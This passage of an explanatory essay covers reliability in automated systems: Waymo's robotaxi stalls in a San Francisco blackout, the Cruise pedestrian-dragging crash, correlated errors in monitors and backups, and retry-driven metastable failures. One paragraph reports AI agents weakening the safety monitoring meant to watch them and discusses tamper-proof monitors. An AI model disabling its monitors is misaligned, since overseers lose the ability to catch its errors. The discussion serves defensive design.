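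At a regulator's conference on 9 January, a Waymo representative refused to say how many cars had stopped, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Three weeks later the company disclosed 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96 percent of these stops, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest.

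These are stops, not cars, and one car could account for several. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, mistakenly refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of the hearing. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, the cars would have crossed more than four signals for each long stop. That success rate would be fairly good for one car on a bad evening, but with hundreds of cars there were enough stops to block streets across the city.

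The city's Board of Supervisors held its hearing on 2 March 2026. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars had obstructed emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and first responders moved at least two of the cars.

Waymo's phone line for first responders was also overloaded. Mary Ellen Carroll, director of the city's Department of Emergency Management, said her staff called it 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. She complained that the city's crews had become "a default roadside assistance" for the cars, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who sponsored the hearing, contrasted the wait with the 30 seconds he said the law requires. The mayor got through much faster by calling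 Waymo's chief executive, and told reporters he had asked the executive to get the cars off the road immediately (Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025)).

Waymo's managers apologised for the disruption and the poor communication. They said they hadn't suspended service earlier because PG&E's estimates of when the power would return had been too optimistic, and because Waymo's practice was to let passengers finish their trips. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed. He called the disruption an "operational management failure", because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once, and said it should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having problems.

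Accounts differ on when the trouble started. Waymo says it was about 5 pm, which would make its response 55 minutes late by Koopman's standard, but Carroll said the city had problems with the cars almost immediately. Waymo could settle the question by publishing when each car blocked traffic and for how long, but it declined to tell the supervisors how long disabled cars had obstructed the streets.

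Koopman's diagnosis fits the evidence well but leaves out an earlier design decision. The managers reacted late on the day, but Waymo had chosen years before to depend on a small pool of people. It introduced the confirmation checks in its early days and kept them as the fleet grew, and it said afterwards that it was adapting them to its current scale.

Too few agents may not have been the only cause of the delays. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can produce longer delays than the shortage alone would. He also noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other. An agent who answers the car at the back of a line of blocked cars achieves nothing until someone has dealt with the car in front. Nobody outside Waymo can tell how much this added to the delays without the company's records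 of the queue.

### More staff, priorities, fewer requests or fewer cars

The obvious remedy is more people. Mahmood wanted Waymo to be able to bring in many more staff in an emergency, and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules requiring backup remote operations (Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*). Keeping enough agents on duty for the worst hour is expensive. In the example with 100 requests a minute, the company would need more than 100 agents, and half of them would be idle when the rate was 50.

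Calling in extra staff costs less but takes time. Suppose 30 more agents start work after 15 minutes, when 450 requests are waiting. The pool can then answer 100 requests a minute, so the queue stops growing but doesn't shrink, and every new request still waits four and a half minutes. Remote staff can't tow a car, so the supervisors discussed whether Waymo could hire workers from companies such as DoorDash to reach stalled cars.

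Priority rules are cheaper and work immediately. If a tenth of the 100 requests per minute come from cars that block an ambulance or a junction, agents can answer those ten first with hardly any wait. The other 90 share the remaining capacity of 60 per minute. After half an hour the queue still holds 900 requests, and an ordinary request waits 15 minutes instead of 13, which is an acceptable delay for clearing the ambulance's route.

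It is hard to know which cars need help most urgently. The firefighters knew, but the line they had to call was overloaded. Waymo told the supervisors that it has since created a form of triage for operational problems and given its hotline staff more training. Its incident manager, Sam Cooper, said the company now makes sure a line of communication stays open during large events (KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*).

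Waymo's main remedy was to tell cars when a region is blacked out, so that they send fewer requests. Jain said that cars at dark signals in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). In the example, cutting the rate from 100 requests a minute to 50 eliminates the queue without adding agents. Halving the time per request would do almost the same, which is a reason to design questions that people can answer quickly.

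Removing the question also removes a check and lets the software cross on its own judgement in more cases. Whether that is safe depends on how often agents stopped a car from making a mistake, and Waymo hasn't published that number. The remedy also relies on information about power cuts, which doesn't help when cars get stuck for other reasons. On 4 July 2026 more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show and blocked it for hours (KQED). Some of the cars in San Francisco's traffic jams had flat batteries and needed a tow (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*).

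Taking cars out of service works against more kinds of event, because the company doesn't need to understand the cause, only to see that help is running short. In the example, the wait passes two minutes when 140 requests are in the queue, less than five minutes after the surge begins. A rule that stopped new trips at that point would act much sooner than managers waiting for news from the electricity company. It would sometimes suspend service needlessly, and passengers may want a ride most during an emergency, so the threshold involves the same trade-off as any other alarm.

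Waymo again paused service in San Francisco on 18 November 2026, when heavy rain flooded streets. It did so only after several cars had stopped in the water and blocked traffic, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Koopman and Cummings both want regulators to set additional permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size, so that companies have to show in advance that they can handle a large-scale failure.

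A pause also takes effect slowly. Cars already on the road have to finish their trips and reach a depot or a parking space, and in a blackout they cross more dark signals on the way, each of which may produce another request. In December Waymo had its cars pull over and park, then brought them back in waves. That keeps the load on the agents down if the cars can find somewhere to stop out of the way.

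## Fallbacks that are unsafe or fail together with the main system

Having robotaxis pull over and park, as Waymo did in the power cut, helps only if the cars are safe where they park, and they may not be. Whatever causes the main system to fail can also disable the fallback, though engineers often assume it won't when they calculate how much the fallback helps.

### The minimal risk condition

SAE J3016, which sets out the car industry's terms for automated driving, defines the *minimal risk condition* as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the name is misleading. The remaining risk doesn't have to be the lowest available, and safety is outside J3016's stated scope.

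A stop meets the definition if the vehicle will stay put and a crash is less likely than if it had kept driving. A car that stops on a wide hard shoulder after a sensor fails clearly meets it. If the same car stops in the fast lane just beyond a bend, it is stable and stopped, but other drivers may be more likely to hit it than if it had driven slowly to the next exit. The definition covers only crashes, so a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance, as happened in the San Francisco power cut, could still meet it.

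Driving to a stopping place can itself be dangerous. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2023), warned in a recall notice that moving a vehicle after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash. The recall followed a collision in which a car stopped, then caused serious harm by driving off to find a better place to stop.

### The Cruise collision

The car belonged to Cruise, the robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors. The two companies commissioned an investigation report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise (2024) later gave the report and analysis to a California regulator. Koopman combined the two documents into a single timeline and advises readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible.

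On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal and stopped in the lane next to the Cruise car's. The main events, timed from the moment the Cruise car hit her, were these:

- **2.9 seconds before:** A human-driven Nissan hit her at 21.7 miles per hour and threw her towards the Cruise car's lane. The Nissan's driver later fled.
- **0.8 seconds before:** She entered the lane about 21 feet ahead of the Cruise car. Braking at that moment would have avoided her, but the car didn't brake.
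- **Impact:** The car had only just begun to slow down and hit her at 18.6 miles per hour. Its left front wheel then ran over her.
- **1.78 seconds after:** The car came to a stop with her underneath.
- **1.83 seconds after:** It began to pull over.
- **Within 5 seconds:** Remote staff connected and saw that the car was already moving.
- **8.8 seconds after:** The car stopped for good. It had dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

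She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software decided whether to pull over or stay put based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It classified this collision as a side impact, for which its programmed response was to pull out of traffic. That response makes sense if another car has scraped the robotaxi's door. Here, the car pulled over because the software had wrongly located the woman beside it when she was underneath.

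According to Koopman, the car diagnosed the impact from what it had been tracking just before. At that moment the car's own body hid much of the woman from its lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the software was also wrong about the car's position. A side camera showed the woman's lower legs throughout, but the software didn't recognise them. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) explains that the car stopped because a wheel was spinning against her body, which the software treated as a loss of traction. Otherwise the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

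Exponent found no failed hardware or software, so a monitor that checked only for broken parts would have detected nothing. The fallback worked as programmed, but it relied on the same faulty information about the street as the main driving system.

Koopman argues that after a collision like this, a car should wait for remote staff before moving. The staff connected about three seconds after the first stop, but they would have needed more time to understand the scene. Collisions are rare enough that these requests would add little to the staff's queue on an ordinary day. He suggests that earlier criticism of Cruise's cars for blocking streets may have encouraged the company to make them move off so quickly.

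Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said that, with its update, the car would have stayed where it was. It estimated that the old software could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles. At the estimated rates, they had a 5 to 39 percent chance of at least one such collision over that distance, so either Cruise was unlucky or its estimate was too low. A fleet that drives four million miles a week, as Waymo's does now, would have such a collision every 2.5 to 25 weeks with the same fault.

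### Missed errors and mishandled errors

Suppose the main system makes dangerous errors at a rate *λ* per hour. The monitor misses a share *m* of them, and the fallback mishandles a share *f* of those the monitor catches. If every uncorrected error causes harm, the rate of harm is

*λm* + *λ*(1 − *m*)*f*.

If the main system makes one error per 1,000 hours, it makes an average of ten in 10,000 hours. A monitor that misses 10 percent of errors misses one of the ten and catches nine. A fallback that fails 1 percent of the time then mishandles an average of 0.09 errors out of those nine, which brings the total to about 1.1 harmful events.

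The 1 percent must be the fallback's failure rate when the main system has gone wrong. Engineers may have measured it under other conditions, for example by triggering safe stops at random moments on ordinary roads. With one error per 1,000 hours, those moments would almost never coincide with an error. The rate could be higher during errors because heavy rain, for example, might blind the detector and also lengthen the stopping distance. If the fallback fails in 20 percent of the situations where the main system errs, it mishandles 1.8 of the nine errors, and the total rises to 2.8 harmful events in 10,000 hours.

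The fallback's failure rate also affects which improvement helps more. If the fallback fails 1 percent of the time, halving the missed errors cuts the total from 1.1 to 0.6, while a perfect fallback would cut it only to 1. If it fails 20 percent of the time, halving the missed errors cuts the total from 2.8 to 2.4, while a perfect fallback would cut it to 1.

A company can estimate *f* by replaying the main system's recorded errors in simulation and starting the fallback from each one. If the fallback fails 20 percent of the time, 50 recorded errors would produce about ten failures, enough to show that an estimate of 1 percent was far too low. A thousand cars would collect 50 errors if each drove for 50 hours.

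### Programs that fail on the same inputs

A *common-cause failure* is one event that disables both the main system and the protection meant to cover for it, such as the failure of a battery that powers both. A spare computer running the same program is a less visible case, because any fault in the program is in both machines. Grosvenor and colleagues cite operating experience from nuclear plants in which such faults are the main common-cause concern. The established defence is design diversity, which means building the second system differently.

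N-version programming applies this defence to software. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. This works best if the teams' mistakes are independent. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption on programs without learned components. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. After each version had passed 200 tests, the researchers ran them all on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

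Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, compared with about 126 if their failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

In one of the subtle shared mistakes, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but can give a different result at a computer's limited precision. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so having the same teachers doesn't explain them.

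Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students objected that the experiment's student programmers had followed a casual process and that the testing was inadequate. They conjectured that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They said that in their own experiment, only one identical pair had appeared among 82 faults found before acceptance.

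Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that counting identical faults doesn't show whether programs fail independently, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the critics had tested their own programs for independence. A NASA study did run that test, on 20 programs, and also rejected independence. This answers the critics better than any defence of the students' work, because the NASA programs were written by a method close to the critics' own.

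Voting still made the programs in the experiment about 17 times more reliable. Single programs failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, and majority votes of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the votes would have failed on only about one, an improvement of more than 600 times. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

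*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Having the programs vote in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and Ron and colleagues conclude that the method is useful.

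Most of that gain came from outvoting one program that accounted for 10,469 of roughly 18,600 failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 each. Voting was much less effective when many programs made the same mistake, computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs. Programs written in different languages and with different companies' tools also shared mistakes, so switching to another supplier's agent does not guarantee different errors.

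### Neural networks that make the same errors

In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) measured the overlap for the kind of network a car would use. They ran seven object detectors on the same images from a driving simulator and compared the results object by object, counting both missed objects and false detections. The table shows two of the 21 pairs. Its last column divides the first percentage by the second.

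| Pair of detectors | Both wrong | At least one wrong | Overlap of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n, from the same family | 15.6% | 25.0% | 62% |
| YOLOv8n and FCOS, of different designs | 7.8% | 27.1% | 29% |

If the errors in each pair were independent, both detectors would be wrong on at most about 4 percent of objects in the first pair and 3 percent in the second. Using a different design therefore helps a great deal but doesn't make the errors independent.

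If a car drives with YOLOv8n and raises an alarm whenever another detector disagrees, the monitor misses every error the two detectors share. That is roughly 80 percent of YOLOv8n's errors with the first partner and 40 percent with the second. These are the values of *m* for the harm calculation, and both are far above the 10 percent in the example.

Adding a detector of a different design helped more than adding a second camera. YOLOv8n alone was wrong on 19.4 percent of objects. When it also processed the view from a camera 30 centimetres to the side, it was wrong in both views on 15.5 percent. YOLOv8n and a detector of a different design were both wrong on 9.6 percent when they processed the same original view. All the images came from one simulated town, so the exact percentages may not hold on real streets.

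Language models, which developers often use to check one another, also share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Replacing a monitor with a more accurate model may therefore help less than its test score suggests, if the main model also makes the errors that remain.

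### A backup simple enough to be perfect

Separately built systems fail together partly because some situations are harder than others. Suppose two systems fail only in the same hardest 1 percent of cases, where each fails 10 percent of the time, so each fails in one case in 1,000 overall. Even if their failures within those hard cases are independent, both fail in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one case in 10,000. Multiplying their overall failure rates would give one in a million.

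Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way around this for an unequal pair of channels. Channel A is complex and will sometimes fail. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning it will never fail in a way that matters. Either channel can bring the system to safety.

The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, that it fails every time A does. But whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, and that fact doesn't make A more likely to fail on a particular occasion. So the two probabilities can be multiplied, which isn't valid for the failure rates of two complex channels. Adding *C*, the probability of a fault common to both, gives

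probability of failure ≤ *C* + *P*(A fails) × *P*(B is imperfect).

Littlewood and Rushby's example is the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, which has no learned component. The main channel has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail no more than once in every 1,000 times the reactor must shut down. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler. If assessors see a 1 percent chance that the backup's design is imperfect, multiplying the two figures gives one in 100,000. They suggest one in 100,000 for *C* as well, and adding it gives a total of one in 50,000, which is 50 times better than the main channel alone. If *C* were one in 1,000, the backup would add nothing to the argument.

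The claim of perfection is hard to support. Evidence can include a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong. A single failure in testing disproves the claim, and Littlewood and Rushby say the channel must then be replaced entirely. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

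A pedestrian detector could serve as channel A, since testing can measure how often it fails, but it is far too complex to be channel B. The verified controller in a Simplex design is a better candidate for channel B, as long as the premises of its proof hold. Even then, both channels can fail together if they share sensors. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 Airbus A330 accident caused by a poor method of filtering sensor readings, for which the aircraft had no separately designed backup. A central weakness of MCAS, the flight-control function on Boeing's 737 MAX, was its dependence on one sensor.

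For the Cruise car, a possible channel B is a rule that the car stays stopped after any collision until a person has checked the scene. The rule only requires the car to detect the collision, which it did, and not to know where the pedestrian is. It could plausibly be perfect at preventing the car from dragging someone, but it would also keep a car stopped on a railway crossing, so the designers would first have to decide which dangers the backup must never allow.

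### Monitors that depend on the system they watch

A monitor can also fail because the system it watches can change it. ABC News (October 2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, reported that AI agents had weakened the safety monitoring meant to watch them. The share of errors the monitor misses is then no longer fixed in the harm calculation. If a disabled monitor misses all ten errors in 10,000 hours, there are ten harmful events instead of 1.1, however good the fallback is.

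To keep an agent from tampering with its monitor, operators can run the monitor where the agent has no permission to change it, and stop the agent if the monitor's signal disappears. A missing signal shows that the monitor has stopped, but a monitor whose checks have been narrowed may still report normal operation. Operators can check for this by occasionally inserting known errors and counting how many the monitor reports, much as Anthropic tested human reviewers with a dangerous command.

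## When retrying helps and when it makes a failure last

A retry uses the same parts a second time, so it has even more in common with the main system than a badly designed backup does. It can succeed only if something relevant has changed since the first attempt, such as a network fault clearing or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van.

### Failures that clear and failures that persist

If each attempt at a request fails 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that three attempts all fail is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. But some requests may fail every time, perhaps because they contain a value the program can't process. If 5 percent of requests are like this and each attempt at the rest still fails 10 percent of the time, the share of requests without an answer after *k* attempts is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1ᵏ. That is 14.5 percent after one attempt, about 6 percent after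 two and about 5.1 percent after three. More retries can't bring it below 5 percent.

A company can detect the persistent failures by recording how often each retry succeeds. In this example, the first retry succeeds for 59 percent of the requests that reach it, the second for 14 percent and the third for less than 2 percent. If all the failures were independent, every retry would succeed for 90 percent.

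A trained neural network usually performs the same calculation on the same input, so rerunning it on the same image repeats the mistake. A new image helps only if the cause was temporary, such as passing glare. Language models generate words partly at random, so a second answer can differ from the first. But an average error rate of 10 percent doesn't show whether retries will work. Three attempts leave one failure in 1,000 if the model has a 10 percent chance of error on every question at each attempt, but one in ten if it always gets the same tenth of the questions wrong.

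A system also needs a sign that the first attempt failed before it retries. A broken database returns an error or nothing, but a learned component's wrong answer can look like a right one, so a monitor has to decide when to try again. Suppose a model gets a hard question wrong in 90 percent of independent attempts, and its monitor rejects 90 percent of the wrong answers and none of the right ones. If the system turns to a fallback after the first rejection, it accepts a wrong answer 9 percent of the time. The chance of accepting a wrong answer rises to 27 percent with up to three retries, and to 47 percent if the system keeps trying until the monitor accepts something, because each retry is another chance to produce an error that the monitor misses.

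### How retries multiply load

Retries also add work. Let *p* be the probability that an attempt fails and *n* the maximum number of retries. The first attempt always happens, the second happens with probability *p*, the third with probability *p*², and so on. The expected number of attempts per request is therefore

1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*ⁿ = (1 − *p*ⁿ⁺¹)/(1 − *p*).

Many requests pass through several services. A phone app may call service A, which calls B, which calls C. If the app, A and B all retry, their retries multiply. In *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, Mehan and Saluja (2026) raise the formula to the power *d* for *d* retrying layers. The table shows the result with up to three retries per layer.

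| Attempts that fail | Load with one retrying layer | Load with three retrying layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 times normal | 1.03 times normal |
| 10% | 1.11 times | 1.37 times |
| 50% | 1.88 times | 6.6 times |
| 100% | 4 times | 64 times |

The figure of 6.6 assumes that half the calls fail at every layer, as they might when a network fault affects all the services. If only C is failing, and each attempt independently has a 50 percent chance of failing, C's load only doubles, because a single success ends the retries at every layer. But if half the requests fail at C every time, its load rises to 32.5 times normal, because each of those requests produces 64 attempts and each of the others produces one.

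On an ordinary day, retries add almost no load and visibly reduce errors, as the top row of the table shows. Marc Brooker, an engineer at AWS, warns in *Metastability and Distributed Systems* (2021) that a team watching only its everyday error rate will conclude that more retries are better, although adding them can turn a small outage into a long one.

Mehan and Saluja also simulated a chain of five services, each running at half its capacity. When 60 percent of requests failed at three of the services, 55.4 percent of requests succeeded without retries and 41.5 percent with three retries each. Retries raised the load only 1.34-fold, not tenfold as their formula predicted, mainly because services rejected requests when their queues were full. The lower success rate is hard to explain, since a 1.34-fold rise would bring the load to only 67 percent of capacity. The simulation is therefore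 weak evidence about how much harm retries do.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

An ordinary overload ends some time after demand falls, as the queue for human help did in the earlier example. In a *metastable failure*, the overload continues after its trigger has gone, because the system's own response keeps producing the excess work. Bronson and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, introduced the term for computing services. In one of their examples, a service normally receives 280 requests per second and handles them without trouble. After a short disruption, the following loop can begin:

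1. A backlog has built up, so new requests wait longer than usual.
2. The wait exceeds the *timeout*, the time after which a client gives up on an answer, and the clients send their requests again.
3. The service now receives 280 new requests and 280 retries per second, which is more than it can handle, so the queue gets longer.
4. The longer queue causes more timeouts, and the clients send more retries.

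The service is busy throughout, but its answers go to clients that have stopped waiting. Brooker describes this state as "Up, but down."

In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) calculated when a service enters this loop. They described the service's state by how many requests were in the queue and how many were waiting to be retried, then worked out which way each state was most likely to move. Their example server handles 10 requests per second and receives 9.5. Clients time out after 9 seconds and retry up to three times.

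In a simulation, demand rose to 20 requests per second for 200 seconds and then returned to 9.5. The queue was still full 600 seconds later. Without retries, the queue would have shrunk by half a request per second, clearing a backlog of 100 in a little over three minutes. Retries keep the queue from draining once it passes a length somewhere between 65 and 100 requests. This range is roughly as expected because a request behind 90 others waits nine seconds, just long enough to time out.

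A service can stay overloaded after a surge ends, even if its normal load is well below capacity. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that normally ran at half its capacity of 10 requests per second, with a five-second timeout and up to five retries. After a ten-minute surge, the server stayed overloaded with a queue limit of 150 requests but recovered with a limit of 35. The likely reason is that 35 requests take 3.5 seconds to process, so every request the server accepts is answered in time. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds, so clients at the back have already timed out when the server reaches their requests.

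### How much spare capacity is enough

If each request can lead to at most *n* retries, the load can rise to at most *n* + 1 times its normal level. A service whose normal load is below 1/(*n* + 1) of its capacity will therefore recover once the trigger is gone, provided the overload doesn't also reduce its capacity. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general version that allows for lost capacity.

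In their slides, Huang and colleagues describe a service that can handle 1,000 requests per second and normally receives 700. Interference from other programs briefly cuts its capacity to 600, retries double the load to 1,400, and the overload continues after full capacity returns. To rule this out, the normal load would have to be below 500 with one retry per request or below 250 with three, and the second limit would leave three-quarters of the equipment idle. In *It Is OK to Be Metastable*, Charapko argues that this much spare capacity costs too much and that operators should accept the vulnerability and manage the risk.

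Retrying is difficult to manage because small differences can decide whether a system recovers. Huang and colleagues ran a replicated database at about 6,200 successful requests per second, with up to four retries per request, and temporarily reduced its main server's computing power. The database recovered from a 10-second reduction of 78 percent but not from a 10-second reduction of 80 percent, after which it completed only about 600 requests per second while clients made around 20,000 attempts. It recovered from the 80 percent reduction when that lasted nine seconds, or when the normal load was about 30 percent lower.

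### Metastable failures in public incident reports

Huang and colleagues searched more than 600 public incident reports from cloud providers and smaller companies to find out how often this happens outside the laboratory. They looked for a temporary trigger, an effect that kept the failure going after the trigger was gone, and typical repairs such as turning requests away. They found 21 metastable failures. The paper's abstract gives 22 because it adds a case from inside Twitter, where some of the researchers worked.

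Retries were the most common sustaining effect. The paper's text lists 11 of the 21 metastable failures as sustained by retries, and its table marks a twelfth, an AWS outage in December 2021, so the share is 52 or 57 percent. Metastable failures made up only about 3.5 percent of the reports searched. Some classifications are uncertain, since many reports gave little detail and the researchers marked some cases as merely plausible.

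These failures are rare but can be severe. They accounted for at least four of the 15 major AWS outages in the decade before the study, and one failure at IBM lasted more than three days. Isaacs and colleagues, several of whom work at AWS, say that retries and similar mechanisms handle the vast majority of failures in public clouds. The survey is therefore a good reason to limit retries rather than abolish them.

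All the cases are failures of computing services, and none of the loops that sustained them involved a learned component. The same arithmetic would apply if waiting cars in a robotaxi fleet repeated their requests for help, but the survey doesn't show that this has happened.

### Is overload the right explanation?

Huang and colleagues explain metastable failures as overload that sustains itself, either because the system creates extra work, as with retries, or because it loses capacity. A web service can lose capacity when its cache, a store of recent answers, is wiped. Every request then goes to the database, which becomes too slow to refill the cache.

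Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Metastability*, argue that such cases are only a small part of what happens in large systems. They prove that, in their model, a metastable failure requires a feedback cycle. Without one, the output depends only on a limited number of recent inputs, so the effects of any disturbance eventually disappear. But a cycle alone isn't enough. An ordinary queue has one, because its length depends on its length a moment ago, and it still empties when demand falls.

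Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, explain metastable failures by how components interact. Each component's response to a disturbance would restore its own normal state, but the response disturbs another component. The failure lasts if the system keeps carrying out the disturbing actions before the restoring ones.

The main case comes from a large gaming platform. A manager program checked that servers were sending regular signals, put any silent server to sleep and woke a spare. After several servers crashed, the remaining ones were so busy that they failed to send their signals. The manager put them to sleep at once, but the spares took longer to wake. This left fewer servers to carry the whole load, so more of them failed to send signals. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed machines were available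 again.

The signal check was a runtime monitor, and the spare servers were its fallback. Both worked as designed, but together they kept the failure going. Farahbakhsh and colleagues propose a manager that delays each sleep command until the replacements have had time to wake. They prove that this design recovers, assuming that servers stop missing signals as soon as enough are active.

They present the case as one that overload doesn't explain. That is only partly convincing, since the servers missed their signals because they were overloaded. But the platform had enough machines in total, and an engineer who looked only at load might have bought more instead of changing the order of two commands.

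The two accounts are compatible for retry storms, although they also seem to disagree about limiting retries. Huang and colleagues recommend a limit, while Farahbakhsh and colleagues say that it doesn't eliminate the problem. In their example, a server can process 35 requests per step and normally receives 30, so even one retry per request could raise the load to 60. A limit rules out the failure only if there is enough spare capacity for all the retries it allows, as Huang and colleagues' theorem also implies. The overload account explains how much spare capacity a system needs, and the interaction account helps more in finding a remedy when a system lacks it.

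### What the remedies cost

A *retry budget* limits retries to a share of total traffic instead of a number per request. If each of three layers may add 20 percent, the load can rise at most 1.73-fold, compared with 64-fold in the worst case above. Once the budget runs out, however, some requests will fail that would have succeeded on a second attempt. In a safety-critical system, routine status updates could use up the budget just before a stop command needs a retry, so such commands need their own reserve.

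Mehan and Saluja tested a retry budget that shrinks as failures increase or when another service reports overload. In their simulation, it avoided nearly all the harm that ordinary retries caused, but in all three scenarios its success rate was slightly lower than with no retries. The test therefore shows that the budget limits harm, but not that the retries it still allows are useful.

Increasing the delay before each retry gives the service time to clear its backlog, and randomising the delay keeps clients from all retrying at once. Of the 113 retry configurations Mehan and Saluja found in popular open-source Python projects, 35 had no delay and only one used a randomised delay. A safety-critical function may not have time to wait. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 14 metres during three typical delays of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 seconds. Delays also can't help if first attempts alone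 exceed the service's capacity.

A *circuit breaker* temporarily stops all requests to a service when too many have failed. The one in the simulation opened when half the requests failed and stayed open for 30 seconds. It did about as well as the adaptive budget and is simpler to build. But it blocks requests that would have succeeded, and the car would travel 600 metres in those 30 seconds. A vehicle therefore needs a fallback that can take over immediately, even if the breakers open across a whole fleet.

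*Load shedding* means that an overloaded service refuses some requests so that it can answer the rest in time. Operators used it in more than half of the incidents that Huang and colleagues studied. In the example of Alvaro and colleagues, cutting arrivals from 9.5 to 8 per second, or refusing about one request in six, let the service recover quickly. It wasn't enough at Twitter, where a long queue filled the computers' memory and clearing unused data from memory slowed the work further. Operators reduced the load to its level before the failure, but the service recovered only when they restarted it.

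Designers also have to decide which requests to refuse. Conference slides published by USENIX, a computing association, recommend exempting health checks, the messages that test whether a server still works. If an overloaded server drops health checks, the system may treat the server as dead and send its work to others, which may then become overloaded too. For the same reason, a vehicle or robot should keep accepting alarms and stop commands even when it refuses everything else. Brooker points out that many services have no clear order of priority for requests, and that a system is harder to reason about if it changes its rules during an overload.

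Retry limits, delays and breaker thresholds that prevent the loop today may stop working when something else changes. The queue limit of 35 in the simulation by Isaacs and colleagues works because the server can process 35 requests within the five-second timeout. If a fault halved the server's speed, processing the same queue would take seven seconds and clients would start to time out again.

Other remedies change the system's structure. If only one of the three layers retries, a request that always fails produces 4 attempts instead of 64. A server can also keep new requests and retries in separate queues and answer the new requests first. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that this could eliminate the failure in their example without the waiting time that longer delays add. The server must be able to recognise retries, and clients whose first attempts failed may wait longer while it catches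 up.

During an outage, many engineers first undo the trigger, such as a faulty configuration. This is necessary if the trigger is still active, but in a metastable failure the retries continue even after the old configuration is restored, so engineers also have to reduce load, add capacity or restart the service.

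## What rollback can and cannot undo

Restoring an old configuration doesn't stop a retry storm that is already under way. Rollback's other limits depend on what engineers restore, because they use "rollback" for at least four different operations.

### Four operations with one name

Suppose a company has a software agent that handles suppliers' invoices. For one invoice, the agent edits a file of payment instructions, changes the supplier's account number in a database and sends $5,000. The new account number turns out to be wrong. The company could respond in four ways:

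- *Version rollback* reinstalls an earlier model or an earlier release of the software.
- *State restoration* returns the agent's saved state, such as its conversation and working files, to an earlier moment.
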